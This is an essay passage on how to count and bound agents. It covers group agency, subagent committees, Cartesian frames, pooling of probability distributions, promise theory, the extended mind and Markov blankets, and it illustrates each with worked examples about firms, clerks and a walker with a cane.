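This doesn't follow, even for consciousness. The definite limits of my experience don't rule out another experience, with its own definite limits, that depends on some of the same neurons. A street can belong to both a parish and a postal district, although each has an exact boundary. The argument therefore depends entirely on the principle about existing the most, which more or less restates the exclusion rule.

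The defence is weaker still for agency, because we have no comparable experience to teach us that agency is definite. We ordinarily say both that a clerk refused to pay and that the firm refused to pay, without supposing that one statement must be false. A rule against double counting is useful if we would otherwise count the clerk and the clerk-with-calculator as two agents. But the exclusion rule also forbids counting both the clerk and the firm, which looks like a mistake.

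### How large can a complex be?

Applying the rule exactly means scoring every group and trying every cut in each one. Twelve units form 4,095 groups, and the largest can be divided in more than four million ways, even before counting the directions of the cuts. *Existence of an infinite family of substrates* (Mayeux, 2026) puts the practical limit at roughly a dozen units. The 43 gates in the block-catching creature form almost nine trillion groups. One shortcut is to skip any group in which some unit has no path of signals to another, because such a group must score 0. Albantakis and colleagues used this shortcut to show that the 43 gates are a local peak, but they could not rule out a higher score in some smaller group of gates or at an intermediate grain.

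Mayeux proves that large systems do not always score lower than one of their own parts, which had seemed possible when only systems with a few units could be analyzed. The proof, which a computer program has checked line by line, concerns a ring of on-off units. At each step, a unit turns on if an odd number of units are on among itself and the next two around the ring. For every ring of eight or more units whose size is not a multiple of three, the whole ring scores at least 4 and every smaller group scores less than 4.

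Because the rule tests for an odd number, a unit that loses even one of its three inputs becomes as unpredictable as a coin toss. The damage done by a cut is therefore the number of units that lose an input. Cutting a ring into two arcs breaks it in two places, and two units lose an input at each break, so the damage is 4 whether the ring has eight units or eight million. If one unit is missing, only one unit still reads across the gap, and a cut through the gap does damage of at most 3.

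So the exclusion rule sets no upper limit on size, and a very large system doesn't need dense connections or a central hub to be the one that counts. We can conclude much less from this result about brains and firms. The rule selects Mayeux's ring over everything inside it, but the proof covers only a ring that is the whole universe, with nothing larger that the rule might select instead. Such a ring also cannot be an agent under the two-part definition, because it has no environment to be open to.

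## When do several agents make up a further agent?

The exclusion rule forbids counting both a firm and the people who work in it as agents. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit defend the opposite view in *Group Agency* (2011). On their account, an agent has beliefs about how things are, aims for how things should be, and the ability to act on both. They argue that a firm can meet these conditions while its members continue to meet them.

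Their main argument comes from a voting problem called the discursive dilemma. Suppose three directors must decide whether their firm should sue a supplier. They agree that it should sue if and only if the supplier delivered late (P) and the contract allows a claim for late delivery (Q).

| | P: delivered late | Q: contract allows a claim | P and Q: sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | yes | yes | yes |
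| Director 2 | yes | no | no |
| Director 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each director's views are consistent, but a firm that adopted every majority view would believe that the supplier was late, that the contract allows a claim for lateness, and that the firm has no claim. If each director is equally likely to hold any of the four combinations of views on P and Q, the dilemma arises in 6 of the 64 possible cases. As the board grows, the proportion approaches one in four.

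Changing the number of votes needed doesn't prevent inconsistency. Suppose the firm's view depends only on how many directors say yes, and the same rule applies to every question. When two directors accept P, one accepts "not P", and the firm has to accept exactly one of P and "not P". So two votes and one vote must give opposite results. If the firm accepts a proposition with two votes, it gets the inconsistent set in the table. If it accepts a proposition with one vote but not with two, it accepts "P and Q" while rejecting both P and Q. List and Pettit published a general proof along these lines in 2002.

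The firm can stay consistent by letting one director decide everything, or by voting only on the reasons and drawing the conclusion from them. In the example, voting on the reasons leads the firm to sue even though two directors think it shouldn't. Now suppose that suing also requires the supplier to be able to pay (R), and only director 1 doubts that it can. A majority accepts each of the three conditions, so the firm sues even though all three directors think it shouldn't.

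List and Pettit infer that a consistent group cannot always base its view on each question only on its members' views on that question. A firm's view on whether it has a legal claim, for example, may also have to depend on what its directors think about other questions. So when we say the firm believes it has a claim, we don't just mean that most of its directors believe it. List and Pettit take this as a reason to treat the firm as an agent with its own attitudes.

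An individualist can reply that the directors are the only agents here. The firm's view is still determined by their votes and a rule they adopted, so anyone who knew both could predict the lawsuit without mentioning what the firm believes. And if all three directors oppose suing, they may change the rule.

List and Pettit accept that the members' attitudes and the way they are organised fix the group's attitudes. They can reply that the clerk's beliefs depend on the clerk's neurons in the same way, and nobody denies that the clerk has beliefs. The supplier can also predict a lawsuit from the firm's stated views without knowing how each director voted. This answer seems right, but it makes the case for treating the firm as an agent rest more on successful prediction than on the dilemma. Three strangers who answered an online poll could get a consistent set of views from the same rule, but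 they would not be an agent, because nobody would act on the result. The argument also takes the list of members as given, so it can't be used to decide whether, say, the firm's outside lawyer is part of the firm.

### Coherence as a test

One way to test whether a group of agents acts as a single agent is to check its choices for waste. Suppose a firm prefers supplier A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a small fee for each switch it prefers. It could pay three fees and end up with the supplier it started with. According to coherence arguments, a system that avoids this kind of waste must behave as though it had a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and always chose the outcome with the highest number.

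John Wentworth pointed out a gap in these arguments in *Why Subagents?*, an online post about systems with incomplete preferences. Such a system may have no preference between two options and keep whichever it already has. Nobody can exploit it through a cycle of trades, yet no ordinary utility function describes it.

The later post *Why Not Subagents?* gives an example in which Wentworth and his co-author, David, share a pizza. They start with plain cheese. Someone then offers them other toppings one at a time, and they switch only if both prefer the new topping.

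| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John vetoes a switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a switch from anchovy to pepperoni. As a unit, the pair has no preference in either case. This can't mean that the pair gives the options equal utility, because mushroom and pepperoni would then have equal utility too, and both John and David prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

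Two coherent agents can therefore form a whole that lacks a utility function. Wentworth proposed the converse, that an unexploitable system with incomplete preferences can be represented as a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto. He had financial markets in mind, where each trader can refuse a deal.

### How many members does the committee have?

A group's choices reveal only the minimum number of members it could have. No single ranking of the toppings reproduces the pair's choices, but two rankings do. A third member who ranked the toppings, from worst to best, as cheese, mushroom, anchovy, pepperoni and sausage could join John and David without changing any choice, because John or David already vetoes every switch the newcomer would veto. An observer who saw only which offers they accepted could not tell whether the committee had two members or three.

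The smallest committee may not be unique either. Suppose a firm uses one of three suppliers and never switches. Two members can produce this behaviour if one ranks the suppliers in the reverse order of the other. The rankings could be ABC and CBA, BAC and CAB, or ACB and BCA, so three different pairs of members fit the same record.

The minimum size of the committee also depends on the system's preferences rather than on the number of people or agents in it. A board of twelve directors with identical rankings acts like a committee of one, and one person who dislikes change may act like a committee of two. Counting the agents inside a system would require finding parts of it that hold the rankings and can block a decision.

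### The committee signs a contract

Wentworth later changed his mind. *Why Subagents?* had considered only direct trades, and a colleague convinced him that members who can also make contracts will do better by giving up some of their vetoes. *Why Not Subagents?* sets out the argument with an example in which John promises not to block the switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David promises not to block the switch from anchovy to pepperoni. These promises give the pair a complete ranking, with sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

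The contract might be a bad deal for David if he lost too many anchovy pizzas. To prevent this, they can randomize whether a promise takes effect and set the odds so that anchovy is exactly as likely as before. The contract then only replaces some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni, a change both of them want.

Assume that each of the three randomly chosen offers in the post's example is equally likely to be any of the five toppings. The chance of getting anchovy then stays the same if John always gives up his veto and David gives up his with probability 7/9. The equal chances and the 7/9 figure are not from the post.

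| Final topping | With vetoes | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mushroom | 10.4% | 5.6% |
| Pepperoni | 23.2% | 28.0% |
| Anchovy | 16.8% | 16.8% |
| Sausage | 48.8% | 48.8% |

Each member's average utility rises from 3.02 to 3.07. The post argues that the same kind of contract works whenever a system prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and some third option. Members will keep signing contracts until no such case remains, and the system then behaves like a single utility maximiser.

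If that is right, coherence is a poor way to count agents. Before the contract, an observer could tell from the pair's choices that they have at least two rankings. Afterwards, the observer would find one ranking and infer one agent, though John and David still disagree about anchovies. The argument also has no obvious limit, because it applies to any set of traders who can make contracts with one another. Wentworth originally asked what utility function the world's financial markets have, and a rule that treated all the world's traders as one agent would not be much use for counting.

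There are good reasons to doubt that contracts go this far in practice. *Why Not Subagents?* presents its argument as informal and lists several weak points. If John and David expect different offers, they may not find odds that both accept. The argument also makes the odd assumption that members plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they respond to an offer. The post suggests that this fits a system whose designer looks ahead for it, and that otherwise members could judge each topping by what they might later exchange it for. Real contracts also cost money to write, and people who hide how much they value something often fail to reach a deal that would benefit both.

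A critic objects, in a reply to *Why Not Subagents?*, that the post considers only one way of acting on incomplete preferences, a "myopic veto rule". Under this rule, the system turns down any offer that ranks below its current option on even one member's utility function. The critic agrees that the rule can leave a system worse off than necessary, but denies that every system with incomplete preferences must follow it. For example, if the pair knew they would be offered anchovy and then pepperoni, they could plan to accept both and move from mushroom to pepperoni, without having to form any preference between anchovy and the other two.

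### Options and outcomes

Members also differ from the whole in what they can do. A firm can sue a supplier for breaching their contract, but none of the firm's directors can do so alone. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) offers a formal way to relate agents through their options. A Cartesian frame is a table with a row for each of the agent's options, a column for each state of the environment, and an outcome in each cell. In the paper's example, a driver chooses a road without knowing the weather, and the number in each cell represents how much she likes that outcome.

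| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Country road | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If the driver commits herself to avoiding the country road, she loses the bottom row. Garrabrant and colleagues call the driver with two rows an additive subagent of the driver with three, because adding options to the smaller agent gives the larger one. Three options form seven non-empty sets, so the driver has seven additive subagents, including herself. All seven are the same woman under different commitments, so an additive subagent doesn't have to be a physical part of the larger agent.

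Multiplicative subagents are closer to the members of a firm. Suppose a payment goes out only if the clerk and the manager both sign, and the invoice may be right or wrong. (This example is not from the paper.) The firm's table has two columns:

| Firm | Invoice right | Invoice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both sign | debt settled | overpaid |
| At least one refuses | debt unpaid | money saved |

Three combinations of choices, in which the clerk, the manager or both refuse, lead to the same outcomes, so they share a row. To get the clerk's table, we move the manager's choice out of the agent and into the environment:

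| Clerk | Manager signs, invoice right | Manager signs, invoice wrong | Manager refuses, invoice right | Manager refuses, invoice wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs | debt settled | overpaid | debt unpaid | money saved |
| Refuses | debt unpaid | money saved | debt unpaid | money saved |

The clerk is a multiplicative subagent of the firm because combining the clerk's options with the manager's gives the firm's options. The manager is part of the agent in the firm's table and part of the environment in the clerk's. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every subagent can be obtained from its larger agent in two steps, first ruling out some of the larger agent's options and then assigning part of the remaining choice to the environment.

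Cartesian frames can represent nested and overlapping agents. In a corporation, a personal assistant can be a subagent of the sales department and of the corporation, but not of the finance department. A clerk can be a subagent of both a firm and a chess club. A theorist can also use the framework to apply one standard of rationality to a group and to its members, which is relevant to the philosophical thesis that rational individuals can form irrational groups and irrational individuals can form rational ones. Research on voting usually asks how to combine preferences over a fixed list of alternatives, whereas in a Cartesian frame the group can have options that no member has.

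But a Cartesian frame does not identify agents. Someone has to divide the world into an agent and an environment before filling in the table, and the mathematics accepts any division. If we swap the rows and columns of the firm's table, the invoice becomes an agent with two options, being right and being wrong. We can also move any part of the environment into the agent. If we group the pigeon on the windowsill with the clerk, the clerk becomes a multiplicative subagent of the clerk-and-pigeon. Garrabrant and colleagues leave probability and a full account of utility for later work, so a frame does not test whether its rows serve a goal. Their theory works well for relating agents that someone has already posited.

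### What should a theory of composite agents include?

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, thinks we lack a good mathematical theory of "hierarchical agency", meaning agents composed of agents that may themselves be composed of agents. He is interested in systems where Dennett's intentional stance is useful on at least two levels, as it is for the clerk and the firm. He compares the present to the time before game theory, when generals and gamblers each knew something about conflict but had no common mathematics for it.

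He wants the theory to describe every level with the same kind of mathematical object. A theory that represented workers as agents and their firm as a contract would not qualify. The theory should also allow levels to hold different beliefs and to have goals about one another, as when a firm wants its employees to be more loyal. He also hopes it could express what it would mean for a whole to be kind to its parts. Cartesian frames use the same kind of object at every level, but as they stand they don't represent beliefs or loyalty.

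One reviewer of Kulveit's proposal wasn't fully convinced that hierarchy is the important idea, but agreed that somebody should work out when a system of agents can be regarded as one agent. Another critic objected to the word "hierarchical", because a theory with three layers that do three different jobs is hierarchical but has no common object. The critic preferred "coalitional", because a coalition usually divides into smaller coalitions.

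The reviewer also sketched a toy model, and called it extremely simplistic. A decision counts as intentional if some belief and some utility function would make it the only best choice. We can apply this test to one agent or to several at once. Suppose two players can each choose heads, choose tails or toss a coin, and both toss a coin. Each player's choice can be intentional, because a player who expects an opponent to anticipate any definite choice does best by being unpredictable. But the pair's joint choice can't be intentional, because whatever utilities the pair assigned to the four possible results, tossing both coins would give it their average, which can't beat the best of them.

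If both players choose heads, each has an intention and so does the pair. Under the keep-all rule, the model therefore yields two agents when they toss coins and three when they both choose heads. However, the test is too easy to pass. Two strangers in different towns who both happen to say "heads" would also have a joint intention, because some utility function rewards exactly that result.

### Members who all gain

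Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, add the condition that every member must be better off in the group, which an accidental pair may fail. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. Its utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome, so it favours the outcomes to which it gives high probability. A composite agent is also a probability distribution, so the model represents members and groups as the same kind of object, as Kulveit wants.

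Lee and colleagues combine the members by logarithmic pooling. Each member i has a distribution Pᵢ and a weight βᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. To get the group's distribution P, we multiply the members' probabilities, each raised to the power of that member's weight, and rescale so that the results add up to 1:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … ÷ Z

Here o is an outcome and Z is the rescaling constant. The formula is equivalent to averaging the members' utilities and converting the result back into probabilities. It gives every member a veto, because if any member assigns an outcome zero probability, the group does too.

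A member gains if its average utility is higher under the group's distribution than under its own:

Σ P(o) log Pᵢ(o) > Σ Pᵢ(o) log Pᵢ(o)

In this example, a clerk and a manager with equal weights must choose whether to keep the firm's present supplier or switch to A or B. The probabilities below follow a method in the paper, with its one adjustable number set to 0.1. The last column shows linear pooling, which averages the members' probabilities.

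| Outcome | Clerk | Manager | Logarithmic pool | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present supplier | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.978 | 0.899 |
| Switch to A | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.0505 |
| Switch to B | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.011 | 0.0505 |

The clerk's average utility rises from −0.33 alone to −0.20 in the logarithmic pool, and the manager gains the same 0.13. Both strongly favour the present supplier, and each gives up a small chance of a switch that the other dislikes. Under linear pooling, the clerk's average utility falls to −0.56, because the group has a 5% chance of choosing B, which the clerk very much wants to avoid.

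Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling can never make one member better off without making another worse off. They compare linear pooling to choosing a member at random and letting that member decide. The result also follows from adding up the members' gains, weighted by their influence. This sum is never positive, because an average of several distributions is at least as uncertain as the distributions themselves are on average.

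They also prove that two agents with different distributions can't achieve this when there are only two outcomes, even with logarithmic pooling. If a member gives the first outcome a probability of xᵢ and the group gives it x, the member's gain is

(x − xᵢ) × log [ xᵢ / (1 − xᵢ) ]

The group's probability always lies between those of its two members. Suppose the clerk gives "pay the invoice" a probability of 0.9 and the manager gives it 0.6. With equal weights, the group's probability is 0.79, so the manager gains 0.08 and the clerk loses 0.25. If the manager instead gives it 0.2, the group's probability is 0.6 and both members lose.

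So whether two people form a composite agent can depend on how finely we describe their options. In the example with three suppliers, we could merge A and B into a single outcome, "switch", without changing anything about the two people or the firm. The clerk and the manager would then have identical distributions, 0.899 for keeping the supplier and 0.101 for switching. Pooling them would change nothing, so the gains would disappear.

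### Where the model leaves the count open

Pooling doesn't fix the number of members. Lee and colleagues prove that any agent in their model can be split into as many different subagents as we like. Suppose an agent favours paying over not paying by odds of 4 to 1. With equal weights, it could be a pool of two members with odds of 16 to 1 and 1 to 1, or 8 to 1 and 2 to 1. It could also have three members, with odds of 16 to 1, 8 to 1 and 1 to 2. (The model also lets us replace a member with identical copies that share its weight, without changing the pool.)

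Requiring everyone to gain rules out many of these divisions, including all the two-member ones just listed, because those involve only two outcomes. But the paper doesn't give a rule for choosing among the divisions that remain. Its other results are more useful for deciding what can't be a composite agent. Some sets of agents can never form a group in which everyone gains, whatever weights they use. Splitting an agent into members that differ only slightly from it also fails to produce such a group.

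If a composite agent requires every member to gain by joining, that condition can hold at one level and fail at the level below. A department may gain by joining a firm while one of the department's two people loses. The firm could then count as a composite of departments but not of people.

A more basic problem with the measure of gain is that an agent can gain without joining a group, just by becoming more decisive. In the supplier example, the clerk gains 0.13 by joining the manager. If the clerk instead stayed alone and became more decisive, by squaring each probability and rescaling, the clerk's average utility would rise by 0.20. An agent's own distribution is rarely the best one for it on this measure, because it would do better to choose its favourite outcome every time. Some of the apparent benefit of joining a group may therefore come from the group being more decisive than its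 members. It would be fairer to compare the group with the best that each member could do alone, but no group could beat that on this measure, because a member alone could already choose its favourite outcome with certainty.

Lee and colleagues designed the model for neural networks, which suit logarithmic pooling. Many networks end by adding up scores for each possible output and turning the totals into probabilities, so any way of splitting the scores into a sum corresponds to a logarithmic pool. The paper uses this to study "personas" in language models. It shows, for example, that if training strengthens a helpful persona without weakening others that point the same way, and the model's overall behaviour stays nearly the same, then an opposed persona must also grow stronger. Lee and colleagues caution that a persona in this sense is a component of the probability model and need not match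 any identifiable circuit in the network. Likewise, successfully dividing a firm into members who all gain would not show that those members exist as separate parts.

### When the observer draws the line

In *Spacetimes with Semantics (II)*, Burgess (2018) uses his promise theory to describe a system as a collection of autonomous agents that make promises to one another. A super-agent is a bounded collection of agents linked by promises. Promises between its members are interior, and promises to anyone outside are exterior. Its surface consists of the members with direct links to the outside, such as a firm's sales staff and receptionist. Burgess doesn't try to find a condition that makes a group into an agent.

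According to Burgess, any observer can in principle choose to treat any group of agents as one entity, whether or not the group itself makes any promises. A customer who can't see inside a firm may deal with it as one agent, while an auditor finds several departments. The count depends on what Burgess calls an agency scale, a named set of things that the observer treats as indivisible. At the scale of molecules, a water molecule is one agent, and at the scale of atoms it is three. A firm and its employees can both be agents on this account, but an observer who adopts a single scale counts either the firm or the employees.

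The water molecule also makes a promise that none of its atoms makes. Two atoms promise to be hydrogen and one promises to be oxygen, but only the three together promise to be water. Similarly, a firm may promise to deliver a thousand chairs by Friday even though no employee could promise that alone. List and Pettit would see this as evidence that the firm is an agent in its own right. Burgess concludes nearly the opposite, because he thinks that for an observer who can make out the atoms, the promise to be water is no longer a promise.

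This seems doubtful for firms. A customer who has met every carpenter and driver in a firm, and knows exactly how they divide the work, still has the firm's promise of a thousand chairs. If the chairs don't arrive, the customer will ask the firm, not the driver, for a refund. Observers can group agents as they please, but some groupings better explain who has promised what.

Burgess describes a kind of group whose boundary looks less optional. Its members cooperate so closely that separating them would break a promise to outsiders, as in an organism whose parts all do different and necessary jobs. But this test would misplace the boundary of a firm. It would count a sawmill as part of a chair-making firm if no other sawmill could supply the right wood, because the chairs would be late without it. It would also exclude a carpenter whose colleagues could easily cover the work.

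## Where does a person using tools end?

When a clerk uses a calculator to catch a double charge, the calculator is either part of the agent that caught the error or part of that agent's surroundings. Deciding which is much like deciding whether a sawmill is part of a chair-making firm.

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argue that things outside the body can be part of a person's mind. They imagine two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes down whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, because the information was in her memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he looked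 it up, because the notebook guides his actions as memory guides hers.

They list four features that make the notebook such a clear case:

1. Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
2. He can get the information easily.
3. He automatically accepts what he reads there.
4. He consciously accepted the information in the past, which is why it is there.

They call the fourth arguable, since people may acquire some beliefs without noticing. The fewer of these features a case has, the less clear it is that the information is one of the person's beliefs.

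Clark and Chalmers make a similar claim about processes, such as calculation, as they do about stored beliefs. If something in the world does a job that we would call thinking if it happened in the head, they count it as part of the thinking. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape 90 degrees in the imagination takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while pressing a button to turn it on the screen takes about 300. Players often press the button just to find out whether the shape will fit. The philosopher Brie Gertler, restating the argument, gives the example of a person who always keeps a calculator clipped to her and consistently uses it.

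Clark and Chalmers extend the conclusion from minds to agents. They think Otto is best regarded as a system made up of a body and a notebook. One objection is that he could lose the notebook, whereas his brain goes wherever he goes. They reply that the connection only has to be reliable. Inga keeps her beliefs when she is asleep and can't consult her memory, so Otto can keep his when he is in the shower and can't read his notebook.

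### Part of the thinking, or only a cause of it?

Critics, most prominently the philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, object that something can be closely causally connected to a mind without being part of it. The clerk couldn't read invoices at night without a desk lamp, and the lamp may be more reliable than the calculator, but nobody thinks it is part of the clerk.

Clark and Chalmers can answer that the notebook and the calculator do things we would call remembering or calculating if they happened in someone's head, and the lamp does not. Clark (2017), in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, supports this by imagining aliens who store some of their memories as fixed images inside their heads. To recall an event, they retrieve the image and interpret it much as they would something they saw. Clark thinks we would count these images as part of the aliens' minds, even though they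 are as inert as the entries in Otto's notebook.

I think this answers the objection that the argument confuses causes with parts, but it doesn't settle how similar two roles have to be. Otto has to read his notebook, while Inga can remember without reading anything, and Clark and Chalmers can only insist that this difference is shallow.

Clark describes an experiment that shows how hard it can be to tell a part of the mind from something that only affects it. Researchers stiffened people's faces with Botox, and those people then read emotional sentences more slowly. Perhaps moving the face is part of understanding such sentences, or perhaps the movement only sends the brain a useful signal. Some researchers hoped that a statistical idea, the Markov blanket, could settle such questions by locating the mind's boundary. Clark uses the idea himself, but he thinks that asking whether the face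 lies inside the mind's Markov blanket just restates the question.

### One cane, two boundaries

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 to identify which variables we need to know in order to estimate another. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside. Once we know the blanket, learning about the outside tells us nothing more about the inside, and vice versa:

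p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket)

The upright bar means "given".

Take a blind person walking with a cane. In a simplified version, the brain chooses left or right, the hand moves, the cane follows, and its tip touches one side of the pavement:

brain → hand → cane → pavement

Suppose each link goes the same way as the one before it 90% of the time. (These figures are invented.) If we know only what the brain chose, we can predict which side of the pavement the tip will touch with 75.6% accuracy. If we know what the hand did, our accuracy is 82%, and also learning what the brain chose doesn't improve it. If we know what the cane did, it is 90%, and neither the hand nor the brain adds anything. So two equations hold:

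p(brain, cane, pavement | hand) = p(brain | hand) × p(cane, pavement | hand)

p(brain, hand, pavement | cane) = p(brain, hand | cane) × p(pavement | cane)

The blanket is the hand in the first equation and the cane in the second. If we count a blanket as part of the system it encloses, the walker ends at the hand in the first case and at the tip of the cane in the second. Both equations hold exactly, so we can't choose between the boundaries based on which equation fits better.

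Four more divisions also pass, even if we insist on the smallest possible blanket and leave something outside it.

| Inside | Blanket | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | hand | cane, pavement |
| Brain, hand | cane | pavement |
| Hand | brain, cane | pavement |
| Cane | hand, pavement | brain |
| Pavement | cane | brain, hand |
| Cane, pavement | hand | brain |

If having a Markov blanket were enough for agency, the keep-all rule would give six agents here, including a stretch of pavement with a cane as its boundary. The formula treats the inside and the outside alike, so we can't use it to determine which side is the walker.

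### Feeling the pavement

A real walker also feels the pavement through the cane, so influences run in both directions, which makes a blanket harder to find. If the brain's command and a bump in the pavement can both move the hand, the two become statistically dependent once we know how the hand moved. For example, if we know the hand jerked left, learning that the brain didn't command it makes a bump more likely.

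*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the same effect with a burglar alarm that either movement or a power surge can set off. Surges and movements are unrelated, but once we know the alarm went off, ruling out a surge makes movement more likely. For this reason, a variable's blanket in a causal graph has to include the other direct causes of its direct effects, as well as its own direct causes and direct effects.

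We can repair the walker's blanket by recording the hand's muscles and its sense of touch separately. *The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) divides blankets in general into active states, which carry influence outwards and which the outside does not affect directly, and sensory states, which carry influence inwards and which the inside does not affect directly. We can treat the cane similarly by recording the hand's push on it separately from the ground's.

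Memory causes another problem. A walker who felt a kerb two steps ago may still remember it, so the brain contains information about the pavement that the hand's present state lacks. The test must include everything the hand has done and felt during the walk, not just its present state. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, therefore apply the independence formula to whole histories. They note that a system whose history has a blanket generally doesn't have one in the long-run statistics of its momentary states.

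The walker can also hear traffic and feel the ground, so the blanket must include the ears and feet. Even after all these corrections, we can still draw the boundary at either the hand or the cane.

### Blankets inside blankets

The neuroscientist Karl Friston (2013) argues in *Life as we know it* that Markov blankets arise whenever things affect one another only at short range, because distant things are then independent once we know the state of what lies between them. The inside of a blanket will appear to model its surroundings and act to preserve itself. Friston and his colleagues call this active inference.

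Kirchhoff, Friston and colleagues argue that living things consist of Markov blankets within Markov blankets, from DNA and the parts of cells up to whole organisms and their environments. In their view, an organ and the organism it belongs to can each have a blanket. They add that a living system's boundary need not coincide with the edge of its body, so it could include a cane.

Kirchhoff and colleagues think that autonomy takes more than a Markov blanket. When two pendulum clocks hang from the same movable beam, their pendulums gradually start to swing in time with each other. The beam is a Markov blanket between them, because each pendulum affects the other only by moving the beam. Kirchhoff and colleagues say that the clocks engage in "mere active inference". An autonomous system must engage in "adaptive active inference", which means choosing among actions by predicting their consequences.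 An animal that can't swim, for example, has to predict what would happen if it stepped off a riverbank, because it can't safely find out by trying.

This extra condition rules out the cane and the pavement, because neither predicts anything. It doesn't help us choose between the walker and the walker with the cane, because both contain the same brain, which makes the same predictions about where the next step will lead.

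### Does the boundary move?

The philosopher Jakob Hohwy uses Markov blankets to argue against the extended mind. He thinks the mind begins where the senses deliver their signals and ends where commands for movement leave, mainly in the spinal cord. One of his worries is that the extended mind implies too many agents. Otto perceives his notebook as an object outside him, but it is also supposed to be part of his mind. Hohwy argues that this requires two overlapping boundaries, and therefore two overlapping agents centred on one organism, which he finds unattractive.

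Clark replies that an agent can survive a change of boundary. A walker's boundary includes a cane while it is in use, but not when it is lost. A caterpillar stays the same animal when it becomes a butterfly, although its body, diet and way of moving change. Clark therefore sees an agent as a continuing process that rebuilds its own boundaries. *The Markov Blanketed Mind* similarly describes the mind's blanket as forming in action and says it can take in objects from the environment.

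This is a good answer to whether losing a cane replaces one agent with another. But Hohwy's problem also arises at a single moment, while the cane is in use and both boundaries exist. Clark accepts that the larger whole contains a smaller one without the notebook, and says that our explanatory interests determine which boundary we emphasise. A doctor treating the walker's wrist would draw the line at the hand, and someone studying how the walker finds a kerb would include the cane. So Clark can say that one agent persists through the walk, but he doesn't get the count of one from the blankets.

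Hohwy suggests choosing the system that keeps its sensory signals predictable on average and over the long run, which he expects will usually be the biological organism. A hunter with a gun deals well with a tiger, but the two don't form a lasting system. This criterion would exclude a calculator that the clerk borrowed for an afternoon, but it gives less reason to exclude a cane that someone has used every day for forty years. That person may have replaced the cane several times, but bodies replace most of their cells too. Clark also points out that infants and adults differ greatly, so the "organism" is not a fixed system over the long run either.

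### In the model or in the world?

Bruineberg and colleagues object to using Markov blankets to find physical boundaries at all. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", which a modeller uses to identify the variables that matter for an estimate, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries between things and their surroundings. They argue that the mathematics of Pearl blankets doesn't show that Friston blankets exist. Conclusions about real boundaries need further philosophical premises, which must be defended separately.

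Bruineberg and colleagues' burglar alarm example shows that a blanket depends on what the model includes. A neighbour, John, has promised to phone if he hears the alarm, but he has tinnitus and sometimes phones when it is silent. The blanket of John's phone call consists of the alarm and the tinnitus. Adding the battery in John's phone to the model would also add it to the blanket, although nothing about John or his house would have changed. They note that whether such details belong in a model depends partly on what we want to know.

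Where the walker with a cane can end also depends on how we choose the variables. If we recorded the hand and cane as a single variable, we could not draw a boundary between them. If we divided the chain into ten links, with the wrist, the handle and so on as separate variables, the walker could end in eight places instead of two.

Given a list of variables, whether the hand separates the brain from the pavement is a fact about the world, so blankets aren't mere inventions. If we had left out the ears, a walker who could hear the kerb would prove us wrong. But Bruineberg and colleagues are right that finding a blanket is not the same as finding the edge of an agent. Some defenders of blankets largely agree. Clark relies on explanatory interests to choose among blankets, and Beck and Ramstead accept that the definition alone is too broad to be useful.

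### Searching for blankets in data

Beck and Ramstead add a preference for the division into objects that gives the simplest accurate description of everything that happens, and they have written an algorithm to search for that division.

The algorithm takes as input a record of many small elements over time, such as the positions of particles or the temperature along a fuse. It assumes that a few large-scale variables drive all the elements, with one set for the environment and two sets for each object (one for its boundary and one for its inside). At every moment, it labels each element as part of the environment, the boundary of a particular object, or the inside of a particular object. An element's label can change, but it can't go from inside to environment without passing through boundary. The algorithm alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the large-scale variables.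 Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each example and kept the result with the best combined score for accuracy and simplicity.

Because the labels can change, the algorithm can follow an object that moves through its material. Beck and Ramstead trained it on 200 simulated flames burning along a fuse. In the best results, it labelled the flame as an object with a boundary at its front and back, and the object disappeared when the flame went out. In some runs it labelled the burnt part of the fuse as the object, but these scored lower.

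For Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls that knock into one another, it found two common solutions. In one, the moving balls are the object and the still ones are the environment. In the other, the still balls are the boundary, the ball swinging on one side is the object, and the ball on the other side is the environment. Both seem reasonable, but the object is different in each.

Those examples used labels for only one object. For a simulated cell made of particles, Beck and Ramstead set a maximum of 11 object labels, and the algorithm found five useful. These marked an early disordered state, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a loose nucleus and a tight nucleus, which did not all exist at the same time. The membrane and the nucleus each got a new label when they changed form, as if the caterpillar and the butterfly were two animals. Eight particles between the membrane and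 the nucleus kept switching labels.

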